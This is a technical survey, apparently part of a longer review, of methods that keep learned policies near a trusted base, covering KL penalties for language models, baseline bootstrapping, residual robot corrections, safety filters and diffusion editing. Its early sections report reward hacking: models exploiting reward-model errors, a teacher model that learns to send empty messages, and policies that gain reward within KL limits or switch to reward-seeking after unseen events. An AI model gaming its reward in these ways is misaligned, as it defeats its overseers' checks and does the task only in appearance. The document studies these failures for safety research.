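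The same 4.6-nat limit allows far worse behavior if it applies only on average. If the trusted policy commits a particular harm one time in a million, a new policy could commit it 38% of the time and stay within the limit by keeping the relative probabilities of all other actions unchanged, whereas a quantilizer could commit it at most 0.01% of the time.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyze the usual training objective. The model earns a reward $r$, often from a second model that predicts which texts people prefer, and pays a penalty for divergence:

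$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \text{with optimum} \qquad \pi^*(x) = \tfrac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, suppose a starting model writes reply B 1% of the time and reply A otherwise, and the reward is 1 for B and 0 for A. The best policy then writes B 2.7% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.6% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Without any penalty, the best policy writes only the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues consider this undesirable even when the reward is perfect, because the model loses its variety.

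The formula also means that the penalty can't remove a behavior. If the starting model has any chance of producing a bad output, the optimal model does too, unless the reward for that output is negative infinity. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) concludes that once training is close to the optimum, making bad outputs rarer lowers the penalized reward.

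The penalty is also meant to keep the model where the reward is accurate. Whether it can depends on how large the reward's errors get. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a million points to a nonsense reply that the starting model would write once in a billion replies. A policy that writes it once in 10,000 replies gains 100 points on average while diverging from the starting model by about 0.001 nats, and its other replies are no better than before. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can always gain high reward this way, with little divergence and no improvement in quality, when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

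The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also searched for strings that one of the models would wrongly score highly. They found that a policy using the best such string 1% of the time would incur 13.35 nats of KL divergence and gain 0.026 points of reward. This kind of failure is therefore probably uncommon with present reward models, though Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality.

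Models also exploit their rewards in less extreme ways, and the penalty has a poor record of preventing this. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to score well with a weak judge, then used a much stronger judge to score the results. The stronger judge's scores revealed similar exploitation with no penalty and with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. However, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that results get further from the ideal as the penalty shrinks and the reward's errors grow, so a strong enough penalty must help eventually, if only by preventing the model from learning much.

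Some developers now drop the penalty altogether because, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they consider it too conservative for training models to reason at length. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained without the penalty improved its average score on five sets of math problems from 41.5% to 54.0%, and including the penalty made relatively little difference. Free generation should do well on math because the answers are easy to check. The result is little evidence about honesty, because the reward for honesty is a guess.

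### Close to an imitation, far from the person

A language model's starting policy is at best an imitation of a trusted person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this undermines the penalty, even when the imitation is very good.

An example with two outcomes shows their first point. Suppose a trusted operator never presses a certain button, and an imitator with limited data gives pressing it a 1% chance. The divergence of the operator from the imitator is $\log(1/0.99)$, about 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the operator, because it sometimes presses the button. If the new policy were allowed a divergence of 1 nat from the imitator, it could press the button 36% of the time.

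Training an imitator makes the person's recorded actions likely, which keeps divergence small in only one direction, that of the person from the imitator. It barely discourages the imitator from giving small probabilities to actions the person would never take. The penalty keeps the new policy near the imitator, but nothing limits the new policy's divergence from the person.

More data would shrink that 1% if the same situation kept coming up, but the main theorem of Cohen and colleagues is about situations that have never come up. It assumes an ideal imitator that gives some weight to every computer program that might describe the person. Shorter programs start with more weight, and weight then shifts toward the programs that predicted the record well. For any such program $H$, there is another that behaves exactly like $H$ until some event $E$, such as the first day of 2040, and then gets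 as much reward as it can. The two make identical predictions before $E$, so no amount of data from before $E$ can favor $H$. The second program has less weight only because it is longer. If the extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits, its weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of $H$.

The same is true of every program that the imitator considers, so after $E$ it gives the reward-seeking behavior a share of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$. If $\Delta$ were 20, that share would be about one in a million, and a policy that switched entirely to seeking reward would add at most about 14 nats of KL divergence from the imitator in total, however long it continued. The extra instructions must describe the event, the reward and a target score, and each description can be short. With more training data, some simple events will already have occurred, but new ones keep arriving. Cohen and colleagues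 prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The imitator alone would rarely act on such a possibility. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. The danger comes from adding an optimizer that searches for possibilities the imitator has not ruled out.

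The theorem shows that such policies fit within a modest limit, but it does not show that training would find them. An ideal imitator would need unlimited computing power, so no real system is one. The argument matters for safety only if getting nearly the maximum reward is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues assume on the basis of earlier work.

Changing the measure of distance doesn't obviously help. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.01 on it would let a policy do something the trusted person would never do 1% of the time, even if the designer knew the person's behavior exactly. Any finite limit on KL divergence would rule this out, because the divergence would be infinite.

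### A teacher who learns to say nothing

To test this in practice, Cohen and colleagues had a language model, Mixtral, write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then trained the teacher's side, rewarding it according to how positive an automatic rater scored the student's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also capped the teacher's total divergence from the original Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation. The cap was a hard limit because, with an ordinary penalty, the model either never learned or, once it found a good strategy, diverged despite the penalty.

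The teacher learned to send empty messages, which tended to get empty replies that the rater scored as neutral (0.5). With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it in the first few messages to establish the silence, and continuing the silence then used almost none. It also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies and so increased the reward. With 10 nats, it was silent only part of the time. In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

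A policy that always does something the imitation would do with a probability of one in 22,000 diverges from the imitation by 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher stayed within its limit relative to the imitation but exceeded it relative to the people in the training data. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat teacher and rose for the 20-nat one, even though the average divergence per token was lower. A developer who monitors only divergence per token would therefore miss the change.

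The experiment supports part of the theory. In it, an optimizer turned a simple but unlikely behaviour into a routine one for a small, one-time penalty. It doesn't show that the behaviour with the highest reward is generally simple, and its reward gave half marks for silence, which made a problem like this likely.

Later work found similar shortcuts under the ordinary penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers models rewarded when their answer agrees with the majority of their own attempts. The penalty applies to every token that departs from the starting model, and the final answer is only a few tokens long, so the way to increase reward that adds the least penalty is to give the same final answer every time and leave the reasoning unchanged. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), researchers rewarded code models for their own confidence. A KL penalty delayed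 the collapse of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses but did not prevent it.

### Asking for help when unsure

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and assigns each action the lowest probability found in any of those models. Suppose three models put the chance of pressing the button at 5%, 2% and 0%, and the chance of leaving it alone at 95%, 98% and 100%. The pessimistic imitator gives pressing a probability of 0 and leaving it alone a probability of 95%. The remaining 5% is the chance that it stops and asks a person for help.

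If the true model of the person is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on divergence from the imitator applies to both. This limit rules out any action the person would never take. If the true model was among the initial candidates, the set can be made large enough to contain it with any desired probability below 1.

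This guarantee requires the imitator to interrupt its work to ask for help. An earlier theorem guarantees that the cubes of the help probabilities have a finite sum over all time, so requests become rarer, but there can still be many of them. For example, a help probability of $1/t^{0.4}$ at step $t$ satisfies the theorem and produces about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

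### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

A simpler rule forbids changes where there is little evidence. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) applies it to a learner that has a fixed set of records and can't experiment. For example, a clinic might give one kind of patient doses A, B, C and D in 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of cases. It has hundreds of records for each of the first three doses but only three for D, and all three patients given D recovered. An ordinary learner might switch everyone to D. Under the rule, any action with fewer than $N_\wedge$ records in a given situation keeps the probability that the existing policy, the baseline, gives it. Only D falls below this threshold, so it stays at 5%, and the other 95% goes to whichever of A, B and C has the best estimated results.

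With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's true performance is no more than $\zeta$ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta = \sqrt{\frac{2L}{N_\wedge}}\cdot\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \;-\; \big(\text{estimated improvement over the baseline}\big), \qquad L = S\ln 2 + \ln\frac{2SA}{\delta}.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. A higher threshold gives a stronger guarantee but leaves less room to improve.

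The guarantee is very weak at realistic thresholds. Laroche and colleagues ran one of their tests on a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, a discount of 0.95 and a total reward of at most 1. At 95% confidence and a threshold of 20 records, the first term of $\zeta$ is about 128, so the formula allows a loss more than 100 times the largest possible loss. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million records.

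The case for the rule therefore rests on experiments. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid test 100,000 times with fresh records. Ordinary learning sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because a move the baseline rarely made might appear only once or twice in the records and look good by luck. The copying rule avoided nearly all of these failures. A looser version, which can make a rarely recorded action less likely but never more likely, did better than the copying rule on most tests, although it has no proof. On a simulated helicopter, an ordinary deep-learning method did worse than the baseline on average, while the copying rule did better.

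On randomly generated problems with a nearly random baseline, ordinary learning, which starts afresh, did better on average than the copying rule and was safer. The copying rule was too cautious until it had plenty of data. With a baseline 90% of the way from random to optimal, only the copying methods stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) made the rule less cautious by replacing its threshold with a limit that tightens gradually as the amount of evidence falls, and kept a proof of safety.

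Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, showed that the rule has a guarantee relative to the true baseline even when the learner has to estimate that baseline from data. This is compatible with Cohen and colleagues' result because the two limits work differently. A KL penalty lets a policy make an unlikely action common if the reward outweighs the penalty. The copying rule doesn't allow this where records are scarce, however large the reward. After an unprecedented event there are no records, so a one-in-a-million action would keep that probability.

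The rule would be difficult to apply to a language model. Almost every conversation is new, so exact counts would be zero nearly everywhere and the rule would forbid any change. The helicopter's exact position and speed also never repeat, so Laroche and colleagues counted similar states instead, using the distance between them. A designer would need a comparable measure of similarity for conversations. If that measure treated an honest reply and a subtly misleading one as similar, the rule would let the model learn the misleading one.

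## Robot experiments on learned corrections and learning from scratch

Differences between robot actions are much easier to measure than differences between conversations, so engineers can set an exact limit on the size of a learned correction and compare the result with a learner that has no base policy.

### How engineers train a correction

With the base policy frozen and the correction starting at or near zero, training needs a way to tell which changes help. A separate neural network, the critic, estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward that the robot can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, training moves this estimate toward

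$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',\, a'_{\text{base}} + a'_{\text{res}}),$$

which is the reward $r$ from that step plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$, where the base policy and the correction act together again. Training also adjusts the correction in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate.

This can go wrong at the start, when the critic's estimates are arbitrary. If the critic happens to rate a nudge to the left above no nudge, the correction learns to push left, even where the base policy's action was right. Silver and colleagues saw success rates dip early in training and then recover. They had tried to prevent the dip by first training the critic alone until its error fell below a threshold. A stricter threshold made the dip smaller but had little effect on how long training took.

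Later studies disagree about whether the critic needs this separate phase. Ma and colleagues found in simulation that it didn't help and often slowed learning. Recording 20,000 steps of the base policy's behavior before training did help, because it kept the critic's estimates accurate. Without any such recording, the correction failed completely on their hardest task, inserting a peg into a hole. But in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), removing the separate phase on a real robot made results worse. In the full method, an operator watches the critic's estimates and presses a key to start training the correction once the estimates distinguish success from failure.

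The choice of algorithm probably explains the disagreement. Ma and colleagues used one that adds a bonus for random behavior to encourage exploration. A correction that starts near zero has almost no randomness, so the bonus becomes a large penalty, and a critic trained alone learns mostly about that penalty instead of the task. The algorithm used on the real robot has no such bonus.

A tight limit on the correction makes the critic's task even harder. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the action the critic evaluates is almost entirely the base policy's choice. Ma and colleagues rescaled the signals inside the critic, which roughly doubled its sensitivity to the correction. With this change and the recorded data, their method reached 90% success on the peg task about six times faster than the best earlier method.

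### Six simulated tasks in 2018

Silver and colleagues compared learning a correction to a base policy with learning from scratch on six simulated tasks, with five runs of each. On the four tasks that involved pushing an object or picking it up, the two methods ended up equally good, but the correction needed less practice. On an ordinary pushing task, where the base policy succeeded about half the time, the correction reached 90% success with about a tenth of the data that learning from scratch needed.

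In the other two tasks, the robot had to pick up a hook and use it to drag a distant object to a target, and it received a reward only when the object arrived. The learner that started from scratch made no real progress, and its gripper never touched the hook. The correction raised success from about 15% to 80% when the position readings were noisy. When the objects varied in shape and the table had bumps that the robot couldn't sense, the correction raised success from 55% to just under 80%.

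The base policy in these tasks was a hand-written program that could already use a hook. Another learner, which used this program only to guide its exploration, began to succeed on the noisy hook task only after five million steps. With the varied objects, it performed slightly better than the program in the end, but much worse than the learned correction. Guided exploration therefore explains part of the correction's advantage, and starting from working behavior probably explains much of the rest.

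### A comparison with equal demonstrations

Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* by giving both learners the same demonstrations. Their method, ResFiT, trains a base policy to imitate the demonstrations, freezes it, and then learns a correction by trial and error. The other learner, Tuned RLPD, has no base policy and trains on the demonstrations together with its own attempts. It uses the same learning algorithm and network designs as ResFiT. The researchers tuned it because the standard version could not solve their harder tasks from camera images. Both learners receive a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

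On a simulated task called Square, in which a robot arm fits a square nut over a peg, both methods, and no others, passed 90% success within 150,000 steps. On the easiest task, moving a can, every method did well, and ResFiT needed about half as many steps as the others. The gap was widest on the hardest task, Coffee, in which a humanoid places a pod in a coffee machine with one hand and closes the lid with the other. ResFiT succeeded almost every time, and Tuned RLPD failed.

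Planning may explain the Coffee result as much as staying close to a draft does. ResFiT's base policy plans a whole sequence of actions at once, called a chunk, while Tuned RLPD chooses one action at a time, and every method without chunks failed on Coffee. Chunks are hard to learn by trial and error because they contain so many numbers. On the study's real robot, a chunk has 870 numbers, compared with 29 for a single action. A frozen base policy lets the robot keep planning in chunks while the correction learns only single actions. This advantage comes from having a base policy and has little to do with limiting the size of the correction.

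Ankile and colleagues also tried more imitation, retraining the base policy on its own successful attempts. The policy remained stable but barely improved, perhaps because its main weakness was precision, which copying its own successes does little to increase.

They then tested ResFiT on a real wheeled humanoid with two five-fingered hands. The base policy had learned from about 1,000 demonstrations to pick up several objects and put them in a container, but it succeeded only 14% of the time with a small woolly ball, which it often failed to grasp. After 134 practice attempts, or about 15 minutes of robot motion, the corrected policy succeeded 64% of the time. In a second task, the robot passed a soft package from one hand to the other and put it in a container. The success rate rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts, or about 76 minutes of motion. For each comparison, the testers ran the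 old and new policies from the same starting position without knowing which was which.

These results show a large improvement over the base policy, but the real-robot experiments compared correction only with the base policy, so they don't show that it beats free generation. People also had to reset the scene after each attempt and mark whether it had succeeded.

Ankile and colleagues conclude that the base policy acts as "an implicit safety constraint", because learners without it settled on faster, more aggressive movements that were unsuitable for a real robot. They give no collision counts or force measurements to support this. The real robot also had force limits at its wrists and software that kept it from hitting itself, so it is unclear how much safety the base policy added.

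They also conclude that the correction cannot discover a fundamentally different strategy while remaining stable. A small correction can fix a reach that misses the ball by a centimeter, but a robot that reaches with the wrong hand needs a new plan. Ankile and colleagues suggest training the base policy to reproduce the corrected behavior and then learning a further correction on top. That would let the robot move further from its original behavior, but each round would also replace the draft that people had come to trust.

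### How good the base policy has to be

Zhu and colleagues tested learned corrections on a robot with two arms, each with a 20-joint hand, performing five tasks with a marker pen, such as removing the cap and writing a word. They found that a learned correction brought little measurable improvement when the base policy succeeded in fewer than about 20% of trials, and consistent improvement when it succeeded in more than about 50%. They attribute this to how rarely a weak base policy reaches a situation where a small change would turn failure into success. They didn't study the range between 20% and 50% systematically, and they don't claim that the thresholds apply to other tasks.

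Other results suggest that the lower threshold is not general. ResFiT improved a policy that started at 14%, and the 2018 correction improved one that started at about 15%. *Robust Online Residual Refinement via Koopman-Guided Dynamics Modeling* (Gong, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested corrections on simulated furniture assembly and reported that an ordinary correction raised success at assembling a round table from about 6% to about 96%.

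The amount of practice probably explains much of the difference. Gong and colleagues say that their kind of training often takes hundreds of millions of simulated steps, whereas the marker-pen robot had at most 150 practice attempts per task. ResFiT also had few attempts, but half of its training data came from successful demonstrations. A weak base policy is therefore a serious handicap mainly when practice is limited and the learner has no other source of successful examples.

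A corrected policy with a high success rate can also do much worse when conditions differ from training. Gong and colleagues tested corrected policies with the furniture parts scattered more widely than in training. Success fell from about 98% to 16% at attaching a table leg, from 96% to 7% at assembling the round table, and from 87% to 17% at assembling a lamp. Their own method, which bases the correction on a prediction of where the base policy's action would lead, did a little better, at 22%, 11% and 19%. The frozen base policy presumably also did worse from the new positions, so these figures don't show that a learner without one would have done better.

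### Other ways to use the base policy

An ordinary residual policy adds its correction to the final motor commands. Zhu and colleagues compared this with adding the correction at an earlier stage. Their base policy describes each hand's movement with nine numbers per time step, and a decoder turns these into positions for the 20 joints. The earlier correction changes the nine numbers before they are decoded. Because the decoder learned from recordings of real hand movements, this usually produces a coordinated movement of the whole hand. A correction to the joints can move each one separately, and in practice they often moved without coordination.

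The earlier correction was clearly better. With the same amount of practice and the same safety limits, it raised success at passing the pen between hands from 70% to 100%, and at rotating the pen within one hand from 50% to 100%. The ordinary correction raised the first to 80% and left the second at 50%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the rise from 70% to 80% is only two more successes, but the gap between 50% and 100% is too large to be explained by chance.

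Both methods correct the same draft but differ in what counts as a small change. Curling all the fingers together may be a small change to the nine numbers but a large one across 20 joints. A designer who limits the distance from a draft therefore has to choose how to measure that distance, and a poor choice can exclude useful changes while allowing useless ones.

The better correction also produced behavior that Zhu and colleagues had not seen from the frozen policy in their trials, such as regrasping the pen when it began to slip. This qualifies the claim that a correction can't find new strategies. A correction can apparently add new recoveries within an existing plan, though that is much less than finding a new plan.

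Retraining the whole policy on more human data was less effective for the time it took. Collecting 100 practice attempts for the correction took a person about 1.2 hours, compared with about 2.0 hours for 100 demonstrations and about 3.9 hours for 100 recordings of an operator taking over from a failing robot. With the same total collection time, policies that learned only from human data reached about 75% success at passing the pen and 55% at rotating it.

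In *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh, 2023), an imitation policy and a newly learned policy each propose an action at every step, and the robot takes the one that the critic rates higher. The new policy can propose any action, however different from the imitation policy's. When its proposal is poor, the robot can still take the imitation policy's action, provided the critic rates that action higher. On a real cloth-hanging task, this method did 2.4 times as well as the next-best reinforcement learning method. The earlier methods had not outperformed plain imitation after two hours of training.

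Ankile and colleagues tested this method in simulation. It did not reach 90% on Square in the time that ResFiT and Tuned RLPD did, and ResFiT also outperformed it on the harder tasks. These results favor the residual form over a looser use of the base policy, although the designers of the residual method ran the test.

### Success without a measure of safety

These experiments mostly measure task success, which is a poor guide to safety. A robot can complete a task while pressing hard enough to damage what it is holding, or fail without doing any harm.

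Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Compliant Policy*, measured contact force as well as success. Their robot arm tips over boxes and cubes with a simple pusher. The learned correction changes only the arm's target position, while the base policy still sets the tool's orientation and the arm's stiffness. They trained the correction in simulation, varying the objects' positions, weights and friction, and penalized contact force above a ceiling.

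In 40 difficult trials on the real robot, the objects started outside the range used in training, received a shove, or were heavier and more slippery than usual. The base policy succeeded in 35 and the corrected policy in all 40. If the two were equally reliable, all five failures would come from the same policy about 5% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement is moderate. The correction reduced the average peak force when flipping a cube from 10.0 to 8.5 newtons, and the force on the other tasks was similar or lower. The corrected policy also finished every task 7–18% faster.

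The lower force probably comes more from the penalty than from the residual form, because a learner starting from scratch could train with the same penalty. The study doesn't include such a learner, so it can't separate the two effects. It does show that the correction did not become more successful by pushing harder.

### Why the smallest change may not serve the task

Tests of safety filters count violations more often, because preventing violations is the filters' purpose. They also reveal a weakness in making the smallest safe change. When a delivery robot is driving straight at a parked car, for example, the smallest change that avoids a collision at each moment is to slow down a little, so the robot ends up stopped behind the car. Steering around the car would have required a larger, earlier change.

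Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, deal with this by training the main policy behind the filter, so that it learns which proposals lead to good results after filtering. (The section on control systems covers a proof that this can work with a perfect filter.) On a simulated driving task, this policy earned an average reward of 19.2 with no violations. When they trained the policy without accounting for the filter's changes, it earned only 9.0, and about 1.6% of runs had a violation. They also trained a new policy behind a finished filter that they left unchanged. That policy earned 18.5 with no violations, which suggests that most of the gain comes from the policy adapting to the filter.

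Their largest test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, walking near a region that represented space occupied by a person. In 4,096 runs, the robot entered the region about 804 times without a filter and twice with one, and the filtered robot kept 97% of the unfiltered reward. An older type of filter, based on a simplified model of the robot, performed almost as well. At a cautious setting, the robot also entered the region twice but earned about 8% less reward than with the new filter. At a less cautious setting, it earned the same reward as with the new filter but entered the region 12 times.

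Zhang and colleagues then had the simulation push the robot at the start of each run. Some pushes were so strong that the robot entered the protected region with every method tested. When no action is safe, their filter chooses the one with the lowest predicted harm. In simulation, the robot learned to fall away from the protected region instead of trying to stay upright.

The filtered robot stayed out of the region in 85.5% of these runs, compared with 21.5% without a filter and 84.5% with the best version of the older filter. It also earned the lowest reward of any method, 80 compared with about 115 to 123 for the others, so a ranking by task performance alone would have put the safest robot last. The safety measure is narrow because it counts entry into the region but not how hard the robot falls or whether anyone would be hurt. The researchers demonstrated the filter on a physical humanoid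 but did not measure how often the robot stayed safe.

### How often a filter or backup takes over

When a filter intervenes often, the learned part's output matters less. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, describe this problem in their earlier design, which added a learned correction to a standard arm controller and passed the result through a filter. On arms with many joints, the filter's activation rate reached about 70%. At that rate, the filter does much of the controlling, so a high safety score may be weak evidence that the learned correction is safe. In the newer design, the network adjusts how strongly the standard controller reacts to errors, instead of adding to its motor commands.

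Frequent switching also makes commands jerky and wears out the motors. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that this happens near the edge of a safe set, where small fluctuations can turn a filter's rule on and off repeatedly. Blending two controllers gives smoother commands, but the controllers can cancel each other out, and the combination is harder to prove safe. Jäger and colleagues therefore prefer a Simplex design.

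A backup that takes over sooner than necessary wastes the speed gained by learning, as happened in the group's 2025 tests. The 2026 design tries to reduce this loss by using several backup controllers instead of one. Before deployment, the engineers calculate the states from which each backup can recover under different conditions. While the robot runs, the system uses the results that fit the current conditions, so it doesn't always have to assume the worst case.

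Jäger and colleagues tested the design first on the robot's equations of motion, then in a detailed physics simulation, and finally on a physical robot. The system stayed safe when they injected faults. On the physical robot, it protected against mistakes by a controller trained only by imitation. The decision to switch took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than 10% of the time between commands. When a robot's equations are complicated, it can be hard to guarantee a worst-case time for filters that solve an optimization problem at every step, and a late solution may not prevent a safety violation.

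## Image experiments on how far an edit departs from its source

A learned correction for a robot can have an exact limit on how much it changes each action, but image editors usually have no such limit. In one common method, the main setting controls how much of the source picture remains when the model starts, but doesn't cap the change to any part of the picture.

### From a noisy source to a new picture

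A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. In training, it learns to predict the random noise mixed into existing pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each step, over tens or hundreds of steps, until a clean picture remains. A text description can steer the process.

Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, showed that a model trained this way can also edit. The user supplies a source, such as a rough painting or a photograph with a few brushstrokes on it. The software mixes the source with noise,

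$$x = \sqrt{\alpha} \times \text{source} + \sqrt{1-\alpha} \times \text{noise},$$

and the model removes the noise from there. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the weights are 0.95 and 0.32, so the source is three times as strong as the noise. The noise hides fine details, such as the edges of a brushstroke, but leaves shapes and colors visible. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the weights are 0.45 and 0.89. The noise is now twice as strong as the source, and little more than the rough layout survives. In both cases, the model fills in whatever the noise hid with details typical of its training pictures.

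Edit strength sets how much noise the software adds, from 0, which returns the source, to 1, which amounts to free generation.

### The 2021 experiments

Meng and colleagues measured faithfulness by the pixel-by-pixel distance between the source and the result. They measured realism by comparing the statistics of the results with those of real photographs and by asking paid workers which of two pictures looked more realistic. When they turned rough paintings of churches into photographs, raising the strength made the results more realistic but less faithful. Strengths between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable paintings, but an all-white canvas needed a higher strength because no realistic picture is close to it.

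"SDEdit: Guided Image Synthesis and Editing with Stochastic Differential Equations" compared SDEdit with methods based on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. These methods search for a picture that the generator can produce and that resembles the source, so every pixel of the result is new. On users' paintings of bedrooms, SDEdit's distance from the source was 32.6, compared with 53.8 for the best GAN method, e4e. Crowd workers found SDEdit's images more realistic in 80% of comparisons with e4e and in at least 95% of comparisons with the other GAN methods.

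Free generation did better on realism in another test, in which users pasted hair or glasses onto a photograph of a face. Workers who saw only the two results found e4e's more realistic in 56% of comparisons. Other workers, who judged how well the results matched the pasted picture, preferred SDEdit's in 66%. e4e had changed the rest of the face about ten times as much as SDEdit, by a measure of visible difference. A newly generated face can evidently look better than an edited one, and a viewer without the source can't tell that it shows a different person. The workers spent only about four seconds on each comparison, so their answers reflect first impressions.

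Image models have improved so much since 2021 that the ranking of these methods no longer matters. The trade-off between realism and faithfulness is still relevant because later work also found it.

### Why no single strength works

Hachnochi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-domain Compositing with Pretrained Diffusion Models*, used SDEdit to turn scribbled objects into realistic ones. At low strengths, the source's flaws survived and the objects still looked like scribbles. At high strengths, the pictures matched the text description but no longer resembled the source.

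High strength can also change what a picture shows. *PIXELS* (Das Biswas, Shreve and colleagues, 2025) combined parts of two photographs and raised the strength until the result reached a fixed score for realism. One combination joined a summer scene to a snowy riverbank. It looked unrealistic at low strength, and at the strength needed to reach the score, the model turned the snow into a cloudy sky. The realism score couldn't be used to detect this error, because the picture reached the score through the invented clouds.

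Hu, Yi and colleagues (2026) offer a rule for predicting how much an edit of a given strength will change an image. In *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing*, they state that the expected distance between source and result is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\alpha}$. Going from $\alpha = 0.9$ to $\alpha = 0.2$ would then make the change about 2.8 times as large. They give no derivation, and the rule depends on a linear approximation, which treats the model's output as shifting in proportion to its input. That is plausible when there is little noise, but with more noise the model may switch from snow to clouds, a jump that a proportional rule can't describe. The rule also predicts only an average, so a particular edit may change the image much more.

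Meng and colleagues proved an upper limit on the total change to an image, and this limit grows with the amount of noise added. But at the noise level they used for editing faces, the limit is larger than the difference between an all-black picture and an all-white one, so it doesn't exclude any possible edit.

### Limiting where a change can fall

A mask marks the pixels that an edit may change. In the masked version of SDEdit, the model denoises the whole picture, but after each step the software overwrites everything outside the mask with the source, plus that step's level of noise. No noise remains at the end, so the area outside the mask is identical to the source.

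This kind of limit is easy to check. Suppose a picture has a million pixels and the mask is a square of 100 by 100 pixels. A program can compare the other 990,000 pixels with the source, and a single mismatch proves that the edit went outside the mask. If they all match, a reviewer needs to look only at the mask, which is 1% of the picture.

Now suppose the rule instead limits the average difference to 0.001. An edit could meet this limit by changing every pixel by an invisible amount, or by turning 1,000 pixels from black to white anywhere in the picture, which may be enough to alter a license plate. A program can calculate the average just as easily, but the reviewer still has to search the whole picture. A KL penalty has the same weakness, because it allows a large change in one behavior if the others stay almost the same.

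Masks can also cause problems. A tight mask prevents a new lamp from lighting the wall behind it, as it should. Hachnochi and colleagues found that masked SDEdit preserved the background but often failed to turn the scribble into a realistic object. Pasting the original pixels back after an edit can also leave a seam. When Meng and colleagues did this with the GAN methods, the seams remained visible even after blending.

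Das Biswas and colleagues soften the boundary by setting a separate strength for each pixel, so that the area around an edit can adapt to it. When 26 people ranked the results of five methods, theirs had an average rank of 1.4 for realism, compared with 3.0 for the next best. However, the check is weaker because pixels near the boundary may now change.

### Do current editors leave the rest alone?

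When someone edits a picture by typing an instruction, such as "add glasses", the model determines which pixels to change. *PaintBench* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 such models on 1,920 edits to pictures of simple shapes, each with exactly one correct result. The score for an edit is the number of correct pixels in the area that should change, divided by the sum of that area's size and the number of pixels wrongly changed elsewhere. Google's Nano Banana 2 had the highest average, 17.1%, and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 16.3%. An ordinary paint program can make all these edits exactly, so a model that operates such a program could avoid much of the problem, but *PaintBench* tested only models that produce the pixels themselves.

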